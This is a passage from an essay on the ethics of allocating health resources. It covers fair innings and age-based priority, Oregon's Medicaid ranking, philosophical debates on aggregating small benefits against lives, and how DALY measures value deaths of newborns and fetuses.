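One answer is that everyone ages. A rule that favours the young gives each person high priority early in life and low priority later, whereas a rule that favours one race gives some people an advantage over others throughout their lives. This is a good answer for people who live under the rule from birth. It does not work for someone who is 75 when a government introduces the rule, because she gets low priority now without having had high priority when she was young.

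Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, describes the natural complaint of an old man who has paid for health care all his life, has never needed it until now, and learns that he is too old to be a priority. But a parent could complain just as much if a hospital refused to treat her child because the old man had paid more tax. Williams thought that arguments of this kind could go on for ever.

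The prioritarian rules also do not use age itself. A 70-year-old who has spent her life at a health weight of 0.5 has had the equivalent of 35 healthy years, and would come before a healthy 50-year-old if both stood to gain the same. This makes the charge of ageism less accurate, though most older patients would see little difference. Applying the rules would require a hospital to know each patient's medical history, so officials would probably fall back on age.

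### Whole lives or the years ahead

All these rules compare whole lives. Thomas Nagel, quoted in *Justice and the elderly*, held that equality between people concerns "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death." The usual reason for comparing whole lives is that the same person lives through every part of a life, so a good decade can make up for a bad one.

The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objects that this ignores serious inequalities. In a case that Davies describes, one group lives well while another suffers, and they change places halfway through their lives. Their lifetimes are equally good, yet something about both periods seems unjust. McKerlie would give weight to how badly off people are when they receive a benefit, as well as to how their lives go overall.

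Davies points out that adding this second concern need not affect choices about who lives. Each of Bognar's patients will die without the drug, so they are about equally badly off now, and the difference in their lifetimes decides who gets it. The second concern matters much more for pain. With the logarithm, an hour of agony counts three times as much for a patient who can expect 25 healthy years as for one who can expect 75. Few doctors would give pain relief on that basis. A sensible compromise would be to use lifetime health to guide life-saving treatment and guarantee everyone relief from severe suffering.

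Some measures count only future health. One is proportional shortfall, the fraction of a person's remaining healthy years that an illness takes away. Everyone in A and B would lose all of theirs, so it gives neither group priority. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs* compares three groups of patients with lifetime totals of 38.5 QALYs for people deaf since childhood, 64.0 for people who became deaf as adults and 76.4 for people who had a stroke. Proportional shortfall differed little between them. The article concludes that lifetime totals better capture the concern for fairness, which seems right if fairness is about how much health people get in total. Several European health services still consider the severity of an illness when deciding which treatments to fund.

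In *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, Żuradzki (2026) develops another future-looking view, which he aims to analyse but not defend. On this view, the worse off are those least likely to survive the near future, so raising one person's chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.5 matters more than raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. The ex post prioritarian rule would treat the two gains alike if the people were otherwise similar, since each adds 0.1 to the expected number of lives saved.

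Żuradzki thinks this view helps explain how governments distribute vaccines. American guidance on flu has long given priority to older people, who are most likely to die if infected, although models suggested that vaccinating the young could prevent more deaths by slowing transmission. Most European countries also put the elderly first for COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, but this is weaker evidence for the view because the policy was meant to minimise deaths.

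His main example shows how much depends on which group an analyst looks at. Two age groups each contain a million people, and there is only enough vaccine for one of the groups.

| Age group | Chance of infection | Chance of death if infected | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 to 64 | 33.4% | 0.75% | 2,505 |
| 65 to 74 | 10% | 2.5% | 2,500 |

The younger group as a whole faces a very slightly higher risk, but among people who will catch the virus, the older ones are more than three times as likely to die. So the view favours the younger group on the first comparison and the older group on the second. The first seems more relevant, because officials must give out the vaccine before anyone knows who will catch the virus. But the view cannot guide policy by itself, because its implications depend on which comparison is used. It also conflicts with the common reaction to Bognar's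 rescue case, since the two patients' chances are the same.

### What surveys on age can show

Many surveys, including IDinsight's in Kenya and Ghana, have found that people want to save the young first. Their reasons are harder to determine. They may think that the young have had less life, that they have more to gain, or that others depend on them. Only the first reason supports the fair innings argument.

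Vermeulen and Krabbe (2018), in *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, report that in studies using imaginary patients, people's choices fitted fair innings best, then proportional shortfall, then severity. In one such study, the patients were aged 40 to 70 and had all been healthy before they fell ill, so it could not show whether people would give extra weight for past illness.

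A 2003 study by Aki Tsuchiya and colleagues came closer to Bognar's case. When treatment would let patients live out a normal lifespan, respondents put the young first. When every patient would gain exactly five years, they ranked the middle-aged higher than before, which suggests they were thinking about work and family responsibilities. This is evidence that not every preference for the young reflects support for fair innings. Similarly, *One and done?* (Huesch 2012) describes surveys in which people favoured younger patients for liver transplants, but the reason they gave most often for their choices was that some patients were more likely to survive and benefit.

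Davies also points out that if a survey says two patients differ only in age, respondents will probably assume that the patients' lives have been equally good so far. On that assumption, the older patient has had more happiness and opportunities as well as more years, so the survey cannot show which of these matters to people.

Oliver tried to separate the reasons for favouring one patient over another by showing 50 people, most of them postgraduate students, the complete health histories of pairs of patients. They valued several states of health, decided which patient in each of five pairs to treat, and wrote down why. In three of the pairs, the patients were of similar ages. No single rule fitted the answers, and 46 of the 50 respondents gave inconsistent reasons across the questions. Some wanted to maximise health, and others to even out lifetime health, reduce suffering or give everyone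 equal access. Oliver concluded that policy might need different rules for different kinds of choice. The sample was too small and unusual to represent the public, but its members were probably better prepared than most people to apply a consistent rule.

Discussion can draw out people's reasons better than a questionnaire. Gauvreau, Wight and colleagues (2023), in *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth*, held four online panels with 45 Canadians in 2021. Members read a summary of the evidence on drugs for rare childhood diseases and then talked for three hours. They overwhelmingly thought that children should come before adults, and one said that children had "a right to have the same amount of time on this Earth" as anyone else. But members often linked this priority to what children might contribute later. However, the panels were about children's medicine, and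 24 of the 45 members were either aged 16 to 21 or caring for a sick child. Only one member was 65 or older.

Williams wanted to measure such preferences and use them in policy. He suggested asking people about two groups of equal size, one with a life expectancy of 78 and the other of 73. One policy adds two years for everybody. Another, at the same cost, adds four years for the worse-off group and nothing for the other group. If someone chose the second policy, researchers would reduce its benefit to three years, then two, until that person switched to the first. The government would follow the preference of the median person, who is always on the winning side of a majority vote.

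Under the logarithm, the second policy is narrowly better at four years and worse at three. Preferring it at three requires a *γ* of about 15. With that *γ* in the worked case, saving one 25-year-old would count for more than saving several million 75-year-olds. Hardly anyone who cares about the gap between the two groups would accept that, so an analyst cannot apply a weight from one kind of question to the other. Someone who still preferred the second policy at two years would be objecting to inequality itself and disagreeing with every prioritarian rule, because the policy would then give the worse-off group no more than the first policy does and take two years from everybody else.

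Majority support also does not prove that a rule is fair to the people it gives the lowest priority. Williams acknowledged that ethicists distrust opinion polls and often cite capital punishment as a case where the public is wrong. He replied that officials have to strike some balance, and that the public's measured views are a better guide than an expert's claim that a principle is widely accepted. This is a fair argument for using surveys to decide how much priority to give the young, provided the questions resemble the actual decision, but a weaker one for letting a mostly younger public decide whether the old may be turned away at all.

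## Many small benefits against one life

Programme C produces more QALYs than saving ten lives, although each patient in C gains only about 18 healthy days. It ranks higher only because of aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people, which lets many small benefits outweigh a large one. Giving extra weight to the worse off does not prevent this. With the logarithm, B ranked above C, but C would rank above B again if it treated 5,600 people instead of 4,000. As long as analysts add gains together, some number of mild pains will outweigh any given number of deaths.

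### Oregon's first list

Oregon's health officials faced this problem in 1990. *Priority setting in health care* explains that the state wanted Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, to cover everyone below the federal poverty line instead of only those below 58 per cent of it. To afford this, it would cover fewer treatments. A new commission had to rank the treatments.

*Medicaid Rationing in Oregon* (Budetti 1991) describes how the commission ranked about 1,600 services. For each service, the commission multiplied the improvement in the patient's wellbeing by the number of years it would last, then divided the cost by the result. The services with the lowest cost per unit of benefit came first.

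Some invented figures show how ranking treatments by cost per healthy year can go wrong. Suppose capping a tooth costs $50 and adds 0.1 of a healthy year in each of five years, or half a healthy year in total, which works out at $100 per healthy year. Removing an inflamed appendix costs $6,000 and saves 50 healthy years, or $120 per healthy year, so the tooth ranks higher. The ranking implies that $6,000 does more good if it caps 120 teeth, because the 120 patients gain 60 healthy years in total, even though removing one appendix adds far more healthy years than capping one tooth.

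The real list had results of this kind. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, gives the example of tooth capping and appendectomies. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, report that treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Every member of the commission found the list unacceptable. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, concluded that the formula could measure the cost of fixing a condition but not how important it was to fix it.

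Bad data may explain much of this. Budetti complained that the commission used hospital charges instead of costs, and that nobody knew how well most of the treatments worked. In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared the 1990 list with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found a rank correlation of −0.08, or almost no relationship.

The health weights were also doubtful. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 evaluation by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes a telephone survey in which 1,001 residents rated health problems from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The questions came from a scale developed in California, which counted a year of wearing glasses as 0.10 less than a year of full health. On that scale, ten people who wear glasses for a year lose as much as one person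 who dies a year early. But nobody had asked the people who rated glasses to weigh them against years of life.

Oregon's ranking is therefore a poor test of whether aggregation is wrong. But better data would not have solved the underlying problem, which is that a minor treatment ranks above life-saving surgery whenever it is cheap enough.

The commission replaced the formula with 17 ranked categories. The first was for acute fatal conditions from which treatment brings full recovery. Members then moved individual treatments by hand. In a new method that took effect in 2008, each treatment gets a score:

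category weight × (healthy years + suffering + other effects) × effectiveness × need for treatment.

Treating a fatal condition has a weight of 40, treating one that would clear up by itself has a weight of 5, and comfort care has a weight of 65. Cost only breaks ties, so a treatment cannot move up the list just because it is cheap enough to give to many people. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that the commission moved fewer than 5 per cent of the entries by hand, compared with more than 70 per cent under the earlier method.

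Oregon is now phasing out its use of rank to refuse treatment. According to Oregon Health Authority's *CMS Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026), the current list has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470. From 1 January 2027, federal officials will no longer let Oregon deny a treatment because it falls below the funding line. The state expects the extra coverage to raise what it pays its health plans by only 0.7 per cent.

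### Should numbers count at all?

Oregon's commissioners objected to weighing minor benefits against lives. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, went much further and denied any duty to save five people instead of one. In his example, David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, and five other people each need a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of survival. He would also toss a coin to choose between saving ten people and saving three, which would save 6.5 people on average.

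Taurek argued that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without doing wrong, so a stranger could also give it to him without doing wrong. He also argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, because each of the five would lose one life, just as David would. He saw no clear meaning in the idea that five deaths are worse than one, except worse for the people who die.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that the first argument would justify too much. Suppose a stranger can save either one person's life or another person's arm. The second person may be allowed to save his own arm, but it does not follow that the stranger may save it and let the first person die. People may give their own interests extra weight, but that does not excuse the stranger. Parfit also denied that equal respect requires a coin toss: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

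The philosopher Frances Kamm gave an argument that avoids adding up losses. Suppose Ravi is alone on one island and Sue and Tom are on another, and a boat can reach only one island.

1. It is worse if Sue and Tom both die than if only Sue dies, because it is worse for Tom and better for nobody.
2. It is just as bad if only Sue dies as if only Ravi dies.
3. So it is worse if Sue and Tom both die than if Ravi dies.

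Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, discusses a related argument about fairness, in which a rescuer can save either Sue or both Ravi and Tom. Ravi's claim balances Sue's, and Tom's claim breaks the tie. If the rescuer tosses a coin anyway, she does what she would have done without Tom there, so his life has made no difference to her decision.

Taurek could reject the second step by saying that Ravi's death and Sue's are impossible to rank, rather than equally bad. Tom's survival then need not make saving Sue's island the better choice, just as a slightly higher salary need not make one of two very different careers the better choice. Michael Otsuka has objected that the tie-breaking argument treats Sue and Tom as a group, which opponents of aggregation want to avoid.

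These replies may save Taurek from contradiction, but they give officials little reason to follow him. If 13 people agree on a rule before they know who will be in the group of ten and who in the group of three, a coin toss gives each a 50 per cent chance of survival, while saving the larger group gives each a 77 per cent chance.

### The partial view

Someone can believe that numbers matter when losses are equal without believing that many minor losses can add up to outweigh a serious one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician called Jones who is working at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment in the transmitter room has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. He will be in agony for an hour unless the station stops the broadcast for 15 minutes to free him. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many millions are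 watching.

This fits Scanlon's broader theory, contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a rule only on their own behalf, so no viewer can complain of more than 15 missed minutes. But comparing people strictly one at a time goes too far. In the worked case, the people in B have the strongest claims because each stands to lose 55 years, so B would beat A even if A saved a million people who would each lose ten years.

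Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle position. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death, but would not let someone die to spare any number of people a very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's rule in five parts, which are roughly:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
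2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right option satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

To apply the rule, suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, and measure strength by healthy years gained. (This leaves out the priority for the worse off in part 3.)

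| Choice | Weaker claim ÷ strongest competing claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or C | 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.5% | A, however many people C treats |
| B or C | 0.05 ÷ 55 = 0.1% | B, however many people C treats |
| A or B | 10 ÷ 55 = 18% | B, by 165 years to 100 |

The order is now B, A, C. If A saved 20 people, it would rank above B, by 200 years to 165. But if the cutoff were a fifth instead of a tenth, the claims in A would not count against those in B, and B would rank higher even if A saved a million people.

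Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that a claim counts if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can easily sympathise with a 75-year-old who wants to live, even at the cost of a 25-year-old's life, but much less easily with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a year of mild pain. This test supports counting the claims in A and ignoring those in C, but it is less clear about harms in between, such as losing a finger or living with severe pain for a year.

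### A chain of smaller harms

Alastair Norcross and Larry Temkin are known for arguments that connect a death to a trivial harm through many small steps. Suppose an official can save either one person from losing 55 years of life or three people from losing 27.5 years each. Helping the three seems better. Helping nine people who would each lose 13.75 years seems better still. If each step triples the number of people and halves the loss, then after ten steps there are 59,049 people who would each lose about 20 days.

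If each step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, then sparing 59,049 people a loss of 20 days is better than saving one person's life. Norcross accepts conclusions of this kind. Temkin uses such chains to question whether a series of improvements always leads to something better. To avoid both views, one must find a step where tripling the number of people and halving the harm to each is no improvement, and it is hard to see which step that would be.

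Under Voorhoeve's rule, the official helps the larger group at every step, because a claim half as strong as the competing claim is relevant. But in a direct choice between the 59,049 people and the first person, she saves the first person. If she could keep revising her choice, she would end up back where she started, as in Gorman's result on the compensation test. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that this cycle causes problems that Voorhoeve has not solved.

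A defender can reply that the rule is for choosing from a given set of options, not for ranking them. If all 11 groups need help at once, the rule gives one answer. With a cutoff of a tenth, losses below 5.5 years do not count, so the official helps the 27 people who would each lose almost seven years.

The trouble is that the official's choice depends on who else needs help. If the choice is only between those 27 people and the next group, 81 people who would each lose about three and a half years, the official helps the 81. If the person who would lose 55 years also needs help, the claims of the 81 no longer count and the official helps the 27, even though that person is not rescued either.

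### Combining decisions

Joe Horton argued that partial aggregation also gives inconsistent advice when groups grow or combine. This table uses the same cutoff of a tenth:

| Decision | First group | Second group | Relevant years | Who gets help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 2 people facing a loss of 50 years each | 1 person facing a loss of 50 years | 100 against 50 | First group |
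| Afternoon | 1,000 people facing a loss of 1 year each | 100 people facing a loss of 5 years each | 1,000 against 500 | First group |
| Both at once | All 1,002 people | All 101 people | 100 against 550 | Second group |

An official who makes the two decisions separately helps the first group both times and saves 1,100 years. If she makes them together, she helps the second group and saves 550 years, because losses of one year no longer count when weighed against a loss of 50 years.

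Testing each claim against the strongest claim on either side, rather than the strongest competing claim, would be worse. Suppose the two people from the morning join the first group in the afternoon, and nobody joins the second. Their claims would make the 1,000 smaller claims on their own side irrelevant, so the first group would lose by 100 years to 500 because it had gained two people with much more at stake.

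In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart describes these as the two horns of Horton's dilemma. He considers the first problem, in which two losing groups together beat two winning groups, "unavoidable but not devastating". He considers the second, in which a group loses after gaining stronger claims, "devastating but avoidable". Voorhoeve's rule avoids it by comparing each claim only with its competitors.

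He is right that the first problem is less absurd than the second, but it is still serious for a health service. Managers often merge or split budgets, and doing so shouldn't change which patients deserve treatment. Cancelling equal claims on each side before applying the cutoff would fix the example in the table. It would not help if the person in the second group faced a loss of 49 years instead of 50, because there would be no equal claims to cancel.

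Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no partial view can be adequate, based on cases involving risk. Most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid a migraine. So it seems right to spare one person a migraine instead of saving another from a one-in-a-billion risk of death. But an official who made that choice 10 billion times would spare people 10 billion migraines and let about ten people die. A supporter of the partial view would condemn the same trade if it were made in a single decision.

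Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same argument works without risk, as the table shows, and that it relies on a doubtful assumption about decisions made over time. The assumption is roughly that a series of choices cannot be wrong if each choice was right when made. It has counterexamples outside this debate. Suppose a woman cannot rank a career in law against one in music. She could reasonably leave a well-paid law job for music, and later leave music for a worse-paid law job, although the two moves together leave her worse off.

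This defence is plausible for one person making a few choices. It is less useful to a government, which expects to make many similar decisions and has to decide whether to judge them one by one or together. Supporters of the partial view would have to say how many decisions belong in one group, and there seems to be no natural answer. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends the partial view against Tomlin's related complaints about consistency, so the debate is not over. But for routine policy, these problems are a good reason to prefer a method that gives the same answer however officials group their decisions.

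### Prospects or outcomes

In the worked case, the people in A and C are different individuals. Suppose instead that the same 4,000 people, all aged 75, have the pain, and that ten of them, though nobody knows which ten, will die unless the government pays for A.

| | Expected gain for each person | What actually happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/400 × 10 years = 0.025 healthy years | 10 people live ten more years |
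| C | 0.05 healthy years | 4,000 people avoid a year of mild pain, and 10 of them die |

C gives each of the 4,000 people better prospects than A, since they lose a 1 in 400 chance of rescue but get something worth twice as much to them. Nobody has a complaint on that basis. But the official knows that ten people will die if she chooses C, even if she doesn't know who they are. Each of the ten will lose ten years so that other people can each avoid losing 18 days. If complaints are judged by these outcomes, the partial view implies that the official should choose A.

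In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends judging by prospects, which philosophers call the ex ante approach. In his main example, which Rüger also discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If a child would otherwise live 80 healthy years and a limp takes away 5 per cent of the value of each year, each child would lose the equivalent of four healthy years with the first vaccine and an average of 0.08 with the second. Any parent would choose the second, although about 1,000 children will die.

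Frick supports this by treating the programme as a million separate gambles. If it would be right to give the second vaccine to one child, it is right to give it to the next one too. No step requires adding one child's benefit to another's, which is how he hopes to count numbers without aggregating. His argument resembles Horton's in moving from many acceptable choices to an acceptable whole.

If officials judge policies by each person's prospects, the right choice can depend on what they know. Suppose a genetic test shows which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect. Those children would now face certain death if officials chose that vaccine, so their claims outweigh those of the children who would get a limp. Officials therefore have to choose the first vaccine, even though the test doesn't change how many children would die or get a limp under either one. Frick argues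 that identified lives have priority for reasons of principle, but Rüger finds his argument unsound and favours judging by outcomes. Broome's sealed box raises the same difficulty, because opening it changes what the government may do but not how many people will die.

Suikkanen adds in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that judging rules by people's prospects can justify objectionable ones. For example, a government might force one person in a million, chosen at random, to take part in lethal medical experiments. If the resulting cures removed a risk of ten in a million, everyone's prospects would improve. Most people would still condemn the policy, because it uses some people's deaths to benefit others.

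But the ex post approach, which judges policies by their outcomes, also has an awkward consequence if officials refuse to add up small benefits. Suppose that a higher speed limit would save ten million people ten hours a year each, but raise each person's yearly risk of death by one in a million. At an illustrative VSL of $12 million, the added risk costs each person $12 a year, while the time saved is worth $150 at $15 an hour. Yet about ten more people would die each year, and nobody else would gain more than ten hours. An official who judged by outcomes and ignored small gains would have to reject the higher limit.

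Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that non-aggregative principles work only in a few odd cases, and that they would forbid all action if they covered all conduct that puts others at some risk. Norcross similarly argues that few people who deny that small benefits can outweigh deaths want speed limits low enough to save every life that lower limits could save. The speed limit example is strong evidence that most people accept some aggregation, or at least accept policies that only aggregation or a concern with prospects could justify.

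Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they had to live with. This seems sensible, because a ban on driving would impose burdens on everyone, including people who would otherwise die on the roads. But an analyst would still have to decide how much weight to give a bad outcome when the person's prospects were good.

### What each view requires of cost-benefit analysis

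An analyst who accepts full aggregation can keep adding up gains of every size. For her, C's ranking first is not a fault in the method, but she should check that the weight for mild pain is accurate.

Judging by prospects is closer to standard practice than it appears, because the VSL comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If everyone would pay more for a policy's benefits than they would need to be paid to accept its risks, the policy passes both tests. The two methods differ when some people bear the risks and others get the benefits. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that the risks of routine activities cannot always be broken down into identical gambles, as those in Frick's vaccine case can. A pedestrian who never drives, for example, gets little from a higher speed limit. An analyst who judged by prospects would therefore have to report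 how each group's risks and benefits change, not just the total, and perhaps recommend compensation.

Judging by prospects can also save fewer lives. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that more deaths can occur among a large number of people at low risk than among a small number at high risk. Suppose one programme would halve a 20 per cent risk of death for 1,000 people, and another would halve a 0.1 per cent risk for a million. The first would prevent 100 deaths and the second 500. But the first lowers each person's risk by ten percentage points and the second by only a twentieth of a point, so people in the first group have much stronger individual claims. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that judging by prospects fits common intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can fit all of them.

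The partial view would require the largest changes to cost-benefit analysis. An analyst would have to sort gains and losses by size per person and leave out any that were too small compared with the largest. Many transport projects would then fail the cost-benefit test, because most of their benefit comes from saving many people a few minutes each. The analyst would also need a cutoff for what counts as too small, and there is no agreed way to set one.

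A simpler option is to pay more for each QALY when it is part of a large gain to one patient. Charlton describes how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the health service in England, did something like this for very rare diseases. When she wrote, its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, but the limit for these diseases was £100,000, rising to £300,000 for treatments with particularly large gains. NICE says it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton argues that its decisions on these drugs match the rule and that NICE has not fully explained them in any other way.

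If an analyst used £20,000 per QALY for C, £100,000 for A and £300,000 for B, the programmes would be worth £4 million, £10 million and £49.5 million. The order is the same as under the partial view, but C would overtake A if it treated more than 10,000 people, and would overtake B if it treated about 50,000. Because every gain still counts, this method avoids the circular choices and gives the same answer whether officials make decisions separately or together. However, other patients lose a lot of health. Charlton estimates that each QALY bought at £100,000 to £300,000 probably displaces between 6 and 60 QALYs elsewhere in the health service.

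## Newborns, and people who exist only because someone was saved

Everyone in programmes A and B is at least 25, but many of the cheapest ways to save a life protect babies. Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, cites 2010 data showing that nearly 800,000 newborns a year in sub-Saharan Africa died in their first week, and about 2 million children died before their first birthday. A health service has to decide how much each of these deaths counts compared with the death of a 25-year-old, and whether to count the children that the people it saves will later have.

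### Is the earliest death the worst?

On the deprivation account, if a full life lasts 80 years, a person who dies at one week loses almost 80 years, one who dies at 5 loses 75 and one who dies at 25 loses 55. The worst time to die is therefore just after a person begins to exist, which most people think happens before birth.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, finds it deeply implausible that a fetus suffers a greater misfortune by dying than a child or a young adult does. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, repeats McMahan's estimate that at least two-thirds of human embryos die naturally before birth. If each of these deaths were worse than a teenager's, preventing miscarriages would be one of the most urgent tasks in medicine, yet governments spend very little on it. People seem to believe that the fetus's loss is itself small. Millum doubts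 the alternative explanation, that they think a fetus loses a great deal but matters less morally.

People agree less about babies. In *'Overlapping Consensus' on Deaths Early in Life*, Greaves (2015) says the intuitive view is that death is worst between the ages of about 15 and 30. But the people IDinsight interviewed in Kenya and Ghana gave the highest priority to children under five.

### McMahan's account

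McMahan starts from a thought experiment of Parfit's. Surgeons transplant each half of a dying man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, so strictly he no longer exists, but he has kept most of what people care about in survival. McMahan concludes that someone's self-interested reason to care about the future comes mainly from psychological links, such as memories, beliefs and plans, and not from being the same person. These links can be strong or weak.

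On his time-relative interest account, the misfortune of a death depends on how strongly the victim is connected, when she dies, to the life she loses. In its simplest form,

misfortune of death = good life lost × strength of connection to it.

A newborn has no plans and no idea that she has a future, so her connection to her life at 30 is very weak. This table uses two invented sets of weights, one for a child whose connection is complete by age 5 and one for a child whose connection develops more slowly.

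| Age at death | Years lost | Loss if complete by 5 | Loss if slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 80 | 8 (weight 0.1) | 8 (weight 0.1) |
| 5 | 75 | 75 (weight 1) | 45 (weight 0.6) |
| 25 | 55 | 55 (weight 1) | 55 (weight 1) |

The newborn's death counts for less than the 25-year-old's as long as her weight is below about 0.69. Which of the other two deaths is worse depends on how quickly the connection develops. (A single weight is a simplification, because even an adult is less connected to her distant future than to next year.)

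Millum proposes that death should start to count at 28 weeks of pregnancy, when a fetus can probably feel pain, and that its weight should be close to 1 by 18 to 24 months after birth and reach 1 by age 5. Five-year-olds have lasting memories and close friendships, and may be afraid of dying. They lack long-term projects, but so do many adults, and nobody thinks those adults lose much less by dying.

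McMahan puts the age at which death is worst later, partly because older people have invested more in their futures. Millum compares this to saying that someone who loses all her money on the stock market is worse off than someone who never had any. That comparison seems right, but Millum's weights still rest on judgement, since no theory explains how much self-awareness should count compared with, say, memory.

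### Objections to the account

If a fetus has almost no interest in its future, it also has almost no interest in avoiding an injury that will make that future worse. McMahan used to answer that the injury would frustrate the strong interests the child would have later. He now thinks this answer fails when an injury shapes a whole life. A woman born with spina bifida because her mother refused to take folic acid may love a partner and children she would not otherwise have had, and may have no reason to wish she had lived without the injury. McMahan still thinks the mother acted wrongly, but he has to explain why in much the same way as he would explain why it is wrong to create a less well-off person instead of a different, better-off one. This is awkward because the injury happened to a particular child.

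Broome objects that the account gives inconsistent advice over time. Suppose a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years unless a doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one. Today the adult has the stronger interest in being alive in 30 years, but by then the former baby will have more to lose. Millum answers that the doctor should judge each patient's connection to her future as it will be when she would die, and so should treat the baby.

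This removes the inconsistency, but it strangely makes preventing the baby's death at 30 worth far more than preventing her death this week. With the weights above, the first is worth 50 years and the second is worth 8. A similar problem arises with illness, which Millum would count by the harm it does at each later time. Preventing a condition that reduces health by a fifth from birth to age 80 is then worth 16 healthy years, twice as much as saving the newborn's life.

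The philosopher Tim Campbell constructed a harder case about two newborns, Alex and Ben, which McMahan tries to answer in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*. The last two columns add up the years lost by each death before 80, first in full and then with the newborn weight of 0.1.

| Option | Alex dies at | Ben dies at | Years lost | Weighted years lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
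| X | birth | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Y | 30 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 70 | birth | 90 | 18 |

The rankings of these three outcomes form a circle. Y seems better than X because Alex gets 30 years and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y to anyone who thinks that a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's. And X seems better than Z, because if only one newborn can live, it should be the one who will live longer.

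McMahan accepts the circle and considers it harmless. Alex's 30 years count as a pure gain compared with X but as an early death compared with Z, so it is not surprising that their value depends on the comparison. If all three options were available, McMahan would choose Y.

This may satisfy someone making a single choice, but an agency needs a measure that gives each outcome one score. If it adds up the weighted losses from deaths, the ranking is not circular, but it puts X first and Y last, which implies that it is better for Alex to die at birth than to live to 30. The weights might help a hospital choose whom to rescue, but an agency that used them to measure a country's burden of disease could count saving a baby as an increase in that burden.

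### Age weights and stillbirths in the DALY

The DALY once weighted years of life by age. A year at age *x* counted as 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*), which is close to zero at birth, 0.68 at age 5, about 1.5 at its peak at age 25, and 0.62 at age 75. The argument for these weights was that children and old people depend on the adults in between.

Age weights like these cannot by themselves make a later death worse than an earlier one, because a baby who dies loses every year a 25-year-old would lose, plus the 25 before them. But the DALY also discounted future years at 3 per cent, so the heavily weighted years of young adulthood counted for less when they were decades away. With both adjustments and a life of 80 years, a newborn's death counted as a loss of 33 years, about the same as a death at 25 (32 years) and less than a death at 5 (36 years) or at about 10 (37 years).

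Critics objected that the age weights valued people by their usefulness to others. The Global Burden of Disease Study, which produces the main worldwide DALY estimates, dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition so that the DALY would measure only lost health. This simplified the measure but did not remove the ethical judgement about early deaths. McMahan points out in *Foreword* that the DALY now counts death just after birth as the greatest loss of all, but death just before birth as no loss.

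A maternity ward therefore averts about 800 DALYs by preventing ten deaths in the first hour after birth, but none by preventing ten stillbirths. Better care can even increase a country's measured burden of disease, by about 80 DALYs for each baby who lives for an hour instead of being stillborn.

McMahan objects that the fetus and the newborn are the same individual, so where it dies can hardly change how bad its death is. Counting every stillbirth as 80 lost years would only move the jump from birth to a point during pregnancy. Millum's curve avoids a sudden jump by starting near zero at 28 weeks, but it gives newborns much less weight than they have now. No option avoids both problems, and the official measure still leaves out stillbirths.

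### The descendants whom analysts leave out

In a 2003 lecture, Broome pointed out that treating the young instead of the old usually also adds people to the world, because the young will have more children (summarised in Shin 2003, *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*).

If the three survivors in programme B have an average of 1.5 children each, and those children live 80 years, they add 3 × 1.5 × 80 = 360 life-years to the 165 already counted. Programme A, which saves people aged 75, adds no life-years through future children.

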